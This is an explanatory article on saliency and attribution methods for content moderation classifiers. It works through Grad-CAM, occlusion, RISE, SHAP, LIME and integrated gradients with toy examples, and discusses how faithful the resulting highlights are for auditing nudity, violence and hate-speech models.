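# Saliency and visualisation methods for explaining content moderation classifiers, and their reliability for audit

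## How a classifier flags a post or an account, and what a highlight shows

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts, images and accounts break an online platform's rules, and what to do about those that do. Large platforms use classifiers for much of this work. These models take in a post, an image or a whole account and return a score for a given violation, such as nudity, violence or hate speech, but no reason for the score. Saliency methods try to explain the score by marking the image regions or words estimated to have influenced it most, usually with a heat map over the image or coloured text.

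Computer vision researchers also use "saliency map" to mean a prediction of where people will look in a picture. They build those maps from eye-tracker recordings and use them for jobs like video compression, which can keep more data for the parts that viewers look at. They can make such a map for a picture that no classifier has scored. A saliency map of a moderation classifier describes the classifier rather than human attention, so it may well highlight a part of the image that no person would look at.

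### From a score to an action

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the usual pipeline with a blog post. Other users report the post, or a keyword filter picks it out, and the platform sends the text to a commercial moderation service. The service returns a score of 0.74, which is above the threshold of 0.65 that the platform has already set for taking action. The platform then either deletes the post automatically or passes it to a person, who checks it against the rules.

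The model produces the score, but the people running the platform choose the threshold, which in a setup like this one is not part of the model. If they had chosen 0.80 instead of 0.65, the same post with the same score would have stayed up, and a saliency method would have produced exactly the same highlight. A highlight can therefore explain, at most, why the post scored 0.74. An auditor would have to ask whoever chose the threshold why that score was enough to remove the post.

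The deployed services that Hartmann and colleagues describe return a separate score for each sub-category of harmful speech. A platform can respond by deleting the post, putting it behind an age barrier, blocking it in some countries, holding it temporarily, attaching a warning or no longer recommending it. Some platforms show human moderators every score as guidance. Others send people only the cases close to the threshold, and a small site with no staff may act on the threshold alone. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the widely used Perspective API, discourages fully automated moderation because the models make mistakes.

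Large platforms split the work in a similar way. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a reviewer. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) adds that the company may remove near-certain violations automatically, while less certain ones join a review queue ordered by virality, severity of harm and likelihood of violation. A post can therefore reach a reviewer partly because it is spreading fast, which a highlight on its words would not show.

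### The models in use in 2026

Platforms have long scored pictures with image networks, which are neural networks trained on labelled images. For text they use transformers, neural networks that represent each word using the words around it. One example is Facebook's XLM-R, which the company trained on 2.5 terabytes of web pages to work across roughly 100 languages, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook’s redoubled AI efforts won’t stop the spread of harmful content*. Multimodal models combine text and image in one representation, which matters for memes, where a harmless caption and a harmless photo can form an insult together.

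These classifiers all learn from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier never receives the text of the policy. Developers label thousands of posts under the policy, and the classifier learns a pattern that separates the posts labelled as violations from the rest. That pattern may not match the policy's rule, which is a large part of why people want highlights.

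The newer approach gives a language model the written policy along with the post. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, returns a conclusion and its written reasoning. A developer can change the rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model. This approach is slow and expensive to run, and OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. In some domains, the company therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and uses the reasoning model only on the posts they flag. A highlight computed for one of these classifiers explains only why the post went to the reasoning model.

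Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, give an unusually concrete view of such a system at Meta. The model receives an instruction, a policy and the content, and it produces a chain of reasoning, a label and a probability. The final decision is still a threshold rule:

violation if P(y = 1 | q) ≥ τ

Here q is the full input, y = 1 means "violates the policy", and τ is a threshold that the developers tune on a separate set of labelled cases. When the model reasons before giving its label, the reasoning has often already determined the answer, so the probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 and the threshold becomes less useful. To correct for this, the researchers sample many chains of reasoning for the same post and average the results.

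Their example prompt also includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent content, so a post's score can depend on things outside the post. A highlight that covered only the post's own words would omit these inputs without showing the viewer that anything was missing.

*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that by June 2026 language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, with a goal of 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. Meta says its models' error rate is 13% below that of human reviewers. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports complaints from Meta employees that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English. Both could be true, since the average error rate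 can fall while the remaining errors are concentrated in a few languages.

Moderation always involves some error. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports a check on Bluesky, a social network that combines human and automated moderation. The researchers labelled posts by hand and judged 83.7% of those that Bluesky had moderated to be unsafe, so about one in six looked harmless to them. They also judged 2.7% of a random sample unsafe, so Bluesky had missed some harmful posts.

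### How flagged posts lead to action against an account

Most platforms connect posts to accounts through strikes. Meta removes a violating post and may record a strike against the account, which expires after one year (Meta, *Counting strikes*). For most violations on Facebook, the first strike brings a warning, and strikes two to six bring temporary limits on particular features (Meta, *Restricting accounts*). The seventh stops the user from creating content for a day, and the penalty lengthens with each further strike, to 30 days at the tenth. TikTok counts strikes by feature and by policy, and permanently bans an account when either count reaches a set number (TikTok, 2023). Both platforms can ban an account for a first violation if it is severe enough.

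Meta's published rules are not quite consistent. *Disabling accounts* mentions 30-day restrictions, or removal of the account, after five strikes, but Facebook's penalty scale has nothing so severe before the tenth strike. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, upheld a permanent ban on an Instagram account that had threatened a journalist, but it raised due process concerns about how Meta disables accounts. The Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* notes that Meta does not make public the restrictions it applies to Instagram accounts before disabling them.

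A platform can also act against an account that has posted nothing that breaks a rule. Meta's policy allows it to act on signals such as liking or saving violating content, or belonging to groups it has removed, and some models score the account itself from its profile and posting patterns. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. A Meta spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, as Wallace recounts, he blamed security systems that had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts. Neither explanation concerns the content of a particular post, so a saliency method would have no word or image region to mark.

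### What a highlight is, and two ways to judge it

A saliency method gives each piece of the input (a pixel, a region, a word) a number, called an attribution, for its part in the classifier's score. Software then turns these numbers into colours, which a person sees as a highlight. Most of these methods are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a model after training without changing it. The alternative is to build a model whose workings are readable from the start, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other.

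The same paper distinguishes between faithfulness and plausibility, which are easily confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

In a made-up example, a classifier gives a score of 0.74 to a post in African-American English whose writer uses a reclaimed slur among friends. A saliency method highlights the slur in dark red, and nearly everyone who sees this accepts the slur as the reason for the score. An engineer then deletes the slur, and the score falls only to 0.71. When she restores the slur and respells one dialect word in standard English, the score falls to 0.40, well under the threshold. The score had depended mostly on the dialect word. The highlight on the slur was plausible but unfaithful, and it hid the kind of fault that somebody should have caught. A highlight on the dialect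 word would have been faithful, but most people would have thought it was a malfunction.

The numbers are invented, but the fault is plausible. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which hate speech classifiers misclassified African-American English. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says more generally that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide spurious correlations, which are patterns that coincided with the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the rule.

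Nobody can therefore check faithfulness by looking at a highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need one. Evidence that a highlight helped its users does not show that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though every highlight was false as an account of the model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) says that highlights are commonly compared with ones drawn by human annotators, but this measures plausibility, so the red slur would get full marks.

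What remains is indirect testing, since no one can observe the model's reasoning and hold the highlight up against it. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They argue for degrees of faithfulness, and for asking whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model, task or kind of input. (The word itself needs some care in this literature. Liu and colleagues use "faithfulness" for how well a model follows its instructions, which is a different property.)

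### Who is asking, and what they can get at

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on who it is for. The developer of a classifier wants to know whether it has learned the rule or a shortcut, so that she can repair the training data. An unfaithful highlight leads her to repair the wrong thing. A moderator with a long queue only wants to know whether a post breaks the rule and which part to read first. The slur highlighted in red might serve him tolerably well, since he has to judge it anyway, but the highlight would also hide a good reason to distrust the score.

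When a platform restricts a user's post or account, she asks why and whether she can contest it. She needs to know the rule and the offending content, and perhaps the history of strikes if her account was restricted, but any single highlight leaves out most of this information.

An outside auditor, such as a researcher or a regulator, asks whether the system treats some groups worse than others over thousands of posts. For Brazil's 2026 presidential election, for example, the electoral court required Meta to explain how its AI tool treats content about each candidate, and Wallace reports that prosecutors found the company had not fully complied. A highlight on a single post would not have answered the court's question, even if it was faithful to the classifier.

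These people also have different levels of access to the model. Developers have white-box access to their own models, which means they can inspect the weights (the numbers set by training) and the gradients (how much the score would shift with a tiny change in each part of the input). People with black-box access can only send inputs and read the scores that come back. Hartmann and colleagues had only black-box access to the five commercial services they audited. The level of access determines which saliency methods a person can use, since some compute attributions from gradients and others need only the scores of many altered copies of the input.

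An ordinary user has less than black-box access. She can post something and see whether it stays up, but she can't see the classifier's score. Open models help only in part. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard and inspect its weights, but a platform that runs it supplies its own policy and decides what to do with the output. An auditor with the weights but not the policy would be explaining a different system from the one the platform runs.

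## Highlighting the regions of an image

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method, require white-box access to the classifier, while occlusion, which covers parts of the picture, needs only black-box access. These methods measure different things, so they can highlight quite different parts of the same photograph even when the software has no bugs.

A toy classifier makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a picture has three patches: bare skin on the left, bare skin on the right, and sky. Each skin patch counts as 1 when it is visible and 0 when something covers it. The nudity score is

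y = min(1, left + right)

The sky has no effect. With both skin patches visible the sum is 2, but the score is capped at 1.

### Gradient maps

A plain gradient map colours each pixel by its gradient, the partial derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. A computer can get the gradients for all the pixels in one backward pass through the network. A colour pixel x has three values (red, green and blue), so the map usually keeps the largest of the three derivatives, ignoring the sign:

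M(i, j) = max over colours c of |∂y / ∂x(i, j, c)|

Because the sign is gone, a bright spot might mark a pixel that pushes the score up or one that holds it down.

The toy classifier shows a bigger problem. If either skin patch changes slightly, the sum stays close to 2 and the score stays at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero and the map is blank, even though the skin is the only reason for the score. Real networks have a similar fault, called gradient saturation, which *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) cites as the cause of maps that cover only part of an object.

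Gradient maps of real photographs also tend to look like scattered dots. SmoothGrad, described in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. Guided Backpropagation alters the backward pass and produces crisp outlines. However, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that Guided Backpropagation's maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical on a photo containing both animals. If a moderation classifier has separate outputs for nudity and violence, a moderator could see much the same outline for both.

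### Grad-CAM, worked by hand

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to give a different map for each label. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly it responded at each place. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to things like parts of objects but the grid still records position.

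The method first gives each feature map A_k a weight for the chosen label. The weight is the average gradient of the label's score y over the Z cells of the grid:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y / ∂A_k(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets every negative cell to zero, an operation called ReLU:

L = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k )

A nudity classifier might have two feature maps on a 2 × 2 grid. The first responds to bare skin in the upper left of the photo, and the second to a surgical drape in the lower right.

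A_1 = [[4, 0], [0, 0]], with weight 0.5

A_2 = [[0, 0], [0, 2]], with weight −1

Weighted sum = [[2, 0], [0, −2]]

After ReLU = [[2, 0], [0, 0]]

The heat map shows a hot spot on the skin and nothing elsewhere. The drape counted against the label just as strongly as the skin counted for it, but on the map it looks the same as a blank wall. If the network's score is the average of the summed grid, this photo scores 0. Without the drape it would score 0.5, with the same highlight.

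Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negatives because maps that kept them sometimes spread beyond the labelled object. That makes sense for finding a cat in a photo, but it is much less helpful to a user whose medical photo a platform has removed, since she would want to know whether the drape had any effect. The same paper suggests reversing the sign of the gradients to remedy this. The weights then become −0.5 and 1, and the resulting map is [[0, 0], [0, 2]], which marks the drape.

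A viewer can also infer very little about the score from the brightness of a Grad-CAM map. In one experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues added imperceptible noise to a photo of a cat and a dog until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99% and both animals practically zero. The Grad-CAM maps for the cat and the dog still marked the right places. The researchers count this as robustness to the noise, but for an auditor it is more of a warning, because an image can produce a neat highlight for "nudity" even when the model gives that label a probability near zero.

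### Why the maps are coarse

In VGG-16, the network used in many of these experiments, the last feature maps are 14 × 14. The input is usually 224 pixels wide, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels. Software stretches the grid over the photo and blends neighbouring cells, which produces soft blobs whose smooth edges contain no information about the model. Each cell also responds to an area larger than its block, so the block is only an approximate location.

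Grad-CAM maps can also be incomplete. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) shows maps that mark only part of a truck or a French horn, and one that does poorly on a picture with several chainsaws. A moderator who saw one highlighted weapon in a crowded photo could not conclude that the other weapons did not affect the classifier's decision.

### What people got out of the maps

In two studies with paid online workers, Selvaraju and colleagues tested Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the output of Guided Backpropagation to get fine outlines inside the highlighted region. Neither study tested the plain heat map that most moderation papers print.

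In the first study, 43 people looked at visualisations of photos that contained two kinds of object, and said which of the two each visualisation depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation alone. Guessing would give about 50%, so even the better result was only modestly above chance.

In the second, 54 people compared explanations from a stronger and a weaker network that had both given the same correct answer. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring the stronger one. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. People could already pick the stronger network from the older Guided Backpropagation maps, and Guided Grad-CAM made them somewhat more confident.

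Later work is less encouraging about how much people learn from such maps. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested a different saliency method, LRP. The maps helped people notice some features that the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output on new images. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews such experiments, including some in which the benefit depended on the type of map, its quality or the type of image.

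None of this tests faithfulness, so Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 photos and found a rank correlation of 0.254. (A value of 1 would mean that the two methods ranked the regions identically, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated.) Guided Backpropagation's correlation with occlusion was lower, at 0.168, but Grad-CAM's agreement was still weak. *GAM* (2021) states that Grad-CAM passed randomisation tests that other methods had failed.

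### Covering parts of the picture

Occlusion is the easiest method to explain to a layperson. Someone covers a region r, runs the classifier again and records how far the score f falls:

a_r = f(x) − f(x with r covered)

If covering a hand lowers a nudity score from 0.80 to 0.30, the hand's attribution is 0.50. Covering part of an image directly measures the model's behaviour, which is why Selvaraju and colleagues used this method as their reference.

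Covering one patch at a time can still miss regions the classifier relies on. In the toy classifier, either skin patch alone is enough to keep the score at 1, so covering only the left or only the right changes nothing, and both get an attribution of zero. The score falls only when both are covered together.

The choice of cover also affects the result. A black or grey rectangle creates a picture unlike those in the training data, and *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) points out that the classifier may respond oddly to it. A black rectangle could be an especially bad choice for a nudity classifier, since pornographic training images may include censor bars and the rectangle itself might then raise the score. The paper instead fills the gap with plausible content from a generative model. This makes the picture more natural, but the highlight then also depends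 on the second model. The score may fall if that model replaces a bare chest with a shirt, but may not change if it generates another bare chest.

RISE, another masking method, deals with overlapping evidence by covering many regions at once. It makes thousands of copies of the image with random parts hidden, and scores each one. A pixel's attribution is the average score of the copies in which that pixel was visible:

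S(pixel) = average of f(x with mask m), over masks m that leave the pixel visible

Suppose each patch in the toy picture has an even chance of being visible. The score is 1 whenever either skin patch is visible, so each skin patch gets an attribution of 1. RISE therefore finds the evidence that the other two methods missed. But when the sky is visible, at least one skin patch is also visible three times out of four, so the sky gets 0.75 despite having no effect. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) reports this fault in a RISE map of a stop sign, where no pixel had a value of zero and it was hard to tell which parts were irrelevant. The paper proposes a correction. In the toy case, subtracting the average score when the patch is hidden is enough, and leaves 0.5 for each skin patch and 0 for the sky.

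LIME and SHAP, two general explanation methods, can also mask images. According to *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022), they divide the picture into superpixels, or groups of neighbouring pixels, and then give each group one number. All these methods are slower than Grad-CAM, which needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. An outsider who sends thousands of masked copies to a commercial moderation service may also face fees and rate limits.

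### Vision transformers and attention maps

Many newer image classifiers are not convolutional networks. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* ("not safe for work"), for example, is a small network on top of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Its version of CLIP is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Each layer mixes information between the tokens in proportions called attention weights.

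Grad-CAM can work on a transformer if the software puts the patch tokens back into a grid. However, many transformers classify the image from one extra summary token that has no location. In these models, the patch tokens no longer affect the score after the last attention layer, so their gradients there are zero and the map is blank unless the user chooses an earlier layer. Even at an earlier layer, each token already contains information from other parts of the picture, so a highlighted cell in the upper left may partly reflect something in the lower right.

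*Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition* (2024) applies Grad-CAM to a video transformer that recognises tennis. The paper presents a map that highlights the moving rackets as a success, and one that highlights the court but ignores the players as a limitation. But the network may have recognised tennis from the court, in which case the second map is faithful and the fault lies with the network. We can't tell from the map alone, but a first test would be to cover the court and run the clip again to see whether the prediction changes.

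Attention maps colour each patch by the attention weight it receives. A large vision transformer has hundreds of sets of these weights, so producing a single map requires combining them. A common method, attention rollout, averages the weights within each layer, accounts for information that bypasses the attention step, and multiplies the results across layers.

Attention weights show how much information a token passes on, but not whether it raised or lowered the score. A plain attention map also isn't specific to any label. This is a serious problem for classifiers built on CLIP, because developers often leave CLIP unchanged and train only a small network on its output. If they replaced a nudity detector with a dog detector, the attention map inside CLIP would stay the same, so it cannot explain a nudity score. Some methods fix this by weighting the attention with gradients of the chosen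 label's score, which again requires white-box access.

### Newer variants and the software

Researchers have published many variants of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ changes how the feature maps are weighted to better handle images with several objects of the same kind. Score-CAM masks the image with the network's own feature maps and measures the score each masked image receives, so it needs no gradients.

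Fusion-CAM, from Dekdegue and colleagues, combines a Grad-CAM map with a Score-CAM map. It removes the weakest parts of the Grad-CAM map, adds the Score-CAM map, and then blends the sum with the Score-CAM map again, pixel by pixel. The blend keeps the higher value where the two agree and moves towards the average where they disagree.

The Fusion-CAM paper reports that its method beats earlier variants on measures such as average drop, which is how far the score falls when the network receives only the highlighted area. But Fusion-CAM also sets its internal weights by giving the network only the highlighted area, so measures of this kind somewhat favour it. The test images were everyday photographs and diseased plant leaves, and all three networks were convolutional, so the gain may not carry over to a nudity classifier built on CLIP.

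Two free libraries for PyTorch, the most common toolkit for building neural networks, cover most of these methods. One of them, pytorch-grad-cam, needs the model itself, a layer to read and a label to explain, plus a short function to rearrange the tokens if the model is a transformer. It sets negative values to zero and rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, so the hottest spot looks equally red whether the image scored 0.05 or 0.95.

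Captum, which Meta developed, includes gradient maps, Grad-CAM and occlusion. Its gradient methods need a model that the software can differentiate, and its Grad-CAM keeps negative values by default. Its occlusion tool needs only a function that returns a score, so an auditor could connect it to a remote moderation service.

### Published highlights on nudity classifiers

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia provide the fullest example in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (2024). They ran three classifiers on ordinary photos of people and examined the photos wrongly flagged as unsafe. They used Grad-CAM for the convolutional classifier and RISE for the other two, which were built on CLIP.

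The Grad-CAM maps marked people eating, hands and women's faces. One CLIP classifier's maps centred on faces in almost every picture. The other's marked women's faces as well, but also sausages and the holes in donuts. That classifier compares each image with 17 undisclosed concepts, and Leu and colleagues suspect that some of these resemble the shapes of the food. (It's a funny result, but also a good example of a highlight revealing something that few people would have thought to check.)

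The researchers inspected these maps but did not test them. They say they can't tell whether the convolutional classifier reacts to eating, open mouths or close-up faces. A coarse map would not easily separate these, since a mouth and the food in front of it can share a cell. Editing the food out of the photos and scoring them again would distinguish between at least two of the explanations.

They also conclude that women's faces were a stronger signal than men's nude torsos. They support this with a map of one photo, in which the highlight falls on a woman's face rather than on the more exposed man beside her. They add that most of the flagged images showed women, which fits the conclusion but does not show that the faces caused the flags. RISE measures real changes in the score, so the highlight is fairly good evidence about that photo, but supporting the general claim would take the same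 comparison on hundreds of photos.

Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, show a limit that even a perfect highlight would have. They ran three open nudity classifiers on 143 artworks that social media platforms had censored, and the classifiers flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of them. They compared the works by eye, without saliency maps, and noticed that those flagged by all three classifiers tended to show the body near the centre, with fewer artistic elements around it.

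A heat map would probably mark the body in both a flagged painting and a pornographic photo. It would show where the classifier found evidence of nudity, but an artist wants to know why the rest of the painting didn't outweigh that evidence. Brushwork or a gallery wall would count against the label, if the classifier used them at all, but Grad-CAM leaves evidence against a label out of its heat maps.

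### A test that hides the highlighted regions

*Image Safeguarding* (Bethany, Wherry and colleagues, 2024) uses attribution to hide as little as possible of a harmful image, so that investigators can still use the rest. The software divides the image into regions, ranks them by average attribution, and masks them one after another until the classifier's label changes to safe or ten regions have been masked.

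Masking the highlighted regions together was usually enough to change the label. It did so for 90.6% of sexually explicit images, 82.0% of cyberbullying images and 72.8% of self-harm images, with masks that hid about 40% of the picture on average. Other regions may also have been enough, and hiding that much of a picture might change the label fairly often wherever the mask went. The published comparisons do not test this by masking regions in random order.

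The choice of saliency method made almost no difference. Grad-CAM, three of its variants and a related method, FullGrad, all scored 90.6% on the sexually explicit images. When the saliency method stayed the same and only the way the software divided the picture changed, success on those images ranged from 19.9% to 90.6%. An engineer choosing between Grad-CAM variants for a job like this should probably decide how to divide the picture first.

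### Violence and extremist symbols

Published maps for violence classifiers are mostly illustrations. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) uses Grad-CAM maps to show where its model picks up the features of guns. *Exploring object-centric and scene-centric CNN features and their complementarity* (2018) does the same for a classifier of human rights violations, with an example for the label "displaced populations". Neither use tests the map. A map centred on a gun doesn't establish that the model recognises guns, because a model that responds to any dark object in a raised hand could produce the same map.

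Locating extremist symbols in an image often doesn't require a saliency method. Clarifai's *Hate Symbol Detector* returns the location of any swastika or Confederate battle flag, so the location is part of the model's output and doesn't have to be reconstructed afterwards. It doesn't show which features led the model to classify a shape as a swastika, which could matter to someone who had posted a Hindu or Buddhist version. Baele, Brace and Naserian (2025), in *More is More*, also use object detection, along with automatic grouping of similar pictures, to study more than 30,000 images from incel platforms. *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025), which studies hateful messages hidden in ordinary scenes, does include maps of the image patches that receive the most attention.

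*AnimalFarm* (2026) uses occlusion to investigate why detectors miss hateful images in which animals replace people. The researchers covered parts of each image and measured the change in the log probability of "hateful". In the versions with human figures, covering stereotyped facial or body features lowered this value. The researchers suggest that the detector relies on human features, which would help explain why it fails on the animal versions.

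They also examined CLIP's response to a racist image of a cat. The queries "watermelon" and "hateful content" both activated the matching parts of the picture, so CLIP still detected the hateful cues with a cat in place of a person. But its responses to the cues and to the cat partly overlapped, which may cause errors in a detector that uses CLIP's output.

Because these occlusion maps show changes in log probability, halving a probability from 0.90 to 0.45 produces the same change as halving it from 0.02 to 0.01, so a region can look important in an image that the detector never came close to flagging. The researchers warn that they selected the image pairs, and that the pairs do not establish a common cause for every error.

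## Highlighting the words of a text

Before a text classifier processes a post, software splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. Common words usually have their own token, while rare, long or misspelt words are split into several. Many saliency methods give an attribution to each token, so someone has to decide how to combine the attributions for a split word before the software can colour it.

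A coding tutorial, *Explaining BERT-based hate speech detection with LIME and Saliency using Captum*, shows how this step can lose information. One of its examples is a German sentence claiming that women are much less assertive. The sentence has six words, but the classifier receives 13 tokens, counting the full stop and two markers for the beginning and end of the text. Each token has an embedding of 768 numbers. LIME, one of the methods explained below, gave a nonzero attribution to only three tokens, the end marker and two tokens near the start. The tutorial's code then averages the attributions of each word's tokens and discards the markers, so the finished highlighting doesn't show that the end marker received any attribution.

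### Two words, two correct answers

Suppose a hate speech classifier scores the made-up post "Those immigrants are vermin", and an engineer tries blanking out "immigrants", "vermin" or both. She gets these scores:

neither word visible: 0.1

only "immigrants" visible: 0.2

only "vermin" visible: 0.3

both words visible: 0.9

The simplest attribution method is occlusion, which removes one word at a time, instead of covering a region of an image, and measures how far the classifier's score falls. For example, if removing "immigrants" lowers a text's score from 0.9 to 0.3, that word gets an attribution of 0.6. If removing "vermin" instead lowers the score to 0.2, that word gets 0.7.

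To compute Shapley values, the engineer instead starts with both words blanked out and adds them back one at a time, in every possible order. If "immigrants" is added first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.2, a gain of 0.1. If it is added second, it raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6. Its Shapley value is the average of these gains, 0.35. The gains for "vermin" are 0.2 and 0.7, so its Shapley value is 0.45.

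The answers differ because the two words have a joint effect. On its own, "immigrants" adds 0.1 and "vermin" adds 0.2, but together they add 0.8, so an extra 0.5 appears only when both are present. Removing either word loses the whole 0.5. Occlusion therefore counts it twice, and its attributions add up to 1.3, which is more than the score. The Shapley calculation gives half of the 0.5 to each word, so its attributions add up to 0.8, the difference between the scores of the full post and the blanked-out one.

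Both pairs of numbers are correct, but they have different uses. The figures 0.6 and 0.7 show how much the score would fall if the post's author deleted one word, while 0.35 and 0.45 divide the score among the words with nothing left over. If she mistook the second kind for the first and subtracted the 0.35 for "immigrants" from 0.9, she would expect the post to score 0.55 without the word, when it would really score 0.3.

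### Shapley values for a whole post

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it into a family of explanation methods called SHAP. For a post with any number of words, the attribution of word i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

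Here F is the set of all the words, S is any subset without word i, and f(S) is the score when only the words in S are visible. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as posts get longer, since a post of 30 words has 2^30 subsets, just over a billion. Software can instead draw random orders of the words and average the gains, which takes about 30 new scores per order. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, scores a sample of subsets and estimates all the attributions together, so it needs fewer scores for similar accuracy. These methods need only black-box access, but their results can vary a little from run to run because the sampling is random.

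Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley values is a proof that only these values meet three requirements they set for attributions. The attributions, plus a base value for the blanked-out input, should add up to the score. Missing words should get zero. If a model changes so that a word adds at least as much as before in every context, that word's attribution should not fall.

However, the proof assumes that f(S) is already defined, and a classifier has no built-in score for a post with missing words. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), how to define this score is often the most consequential choice in the calculation. An engineer might fill the gaps with words taken at random from other posts, which can produce nonsense, or only with words that suit the remaining context, so that "Those ___ are vermin" becomes "Those rats are vermin". The two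 approaches are guaranteed to agree only if words occur independently of one another, which they don't in sentences.

### LIME: fitting a simple model around one post

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates the classifier near one post with a much simpler model. The software makes many copies of the post with random words missing and gets the classifier's score f(z) for each copy z. It then fits a linear formula

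g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + ... + w_d z_d

where z_j is 1 if word j is present in the copy and 0 if it is missing. The fitted coefficients w_1 to w_d are the attributions. Copies that resemble the original post count for more in the fit, which minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)

D(z) is the copy's distance from the original, and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. LIME also limits the number of words in the explanation, to keep it readable.

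Like Kernel SHAP, LIME needs only black-box access. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of the input to explain a prediction from a fairly simple classifier, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from a large network takes longer.

The two-word example shows how much depends on the weights. If all four versions of the post count equally, the best linear fit gives 0.35 to "immigrants" and 0.45 to "vermin", the same as the Shapley values. But if the version with both words missing counts for almost nothing, because it is the least like the original, the attributions move to 0.6 and 0.7, the same as occlusion. LIME can therefore give either of the two correct answers, or anything in between, depending on a setting that hardly anyone who looks at a highlight will have heard of. (Kernel SHAP is really LIME's regression with the weights fixed so that it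 always gives the Shapley values.)

With equal weights, the linear formula also predicts 0.775 for the full post instead of 0.9, since no sum of separate word effects can reproduce a joint effect. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly non-linear classifier may have no faithful linear explanation, even for texts close to a single post. They point out that the software can measure the formula's fit and show it to the user. This seems well worth doing, since it warns users of a poor fit with no extra work. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting a LIME explanation introduces several sources of uncertainty.

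LIME also treats a text as a bag of words. By default, removing a word removes every occurrence of it (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*). If someone quotes a slur to condemn it and then uses it herself, both occurrences get the same colour.

Even so, LIME has exposed serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right on 94% of new examples from the same collection, so its accuracy did not reveal a problem. But LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

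### Integrated gradients

Someone with white-box access can use gradients, but plain gradients suffer from saturation in text just as they do in images. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get round this with integrated gradients. Their method starts at a neutral baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

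IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1

F is the classifier's score and x_i is one number in the embeddings. With 768 numbers per token, the method produces 768 attributions for each token, which the software normally adds together.

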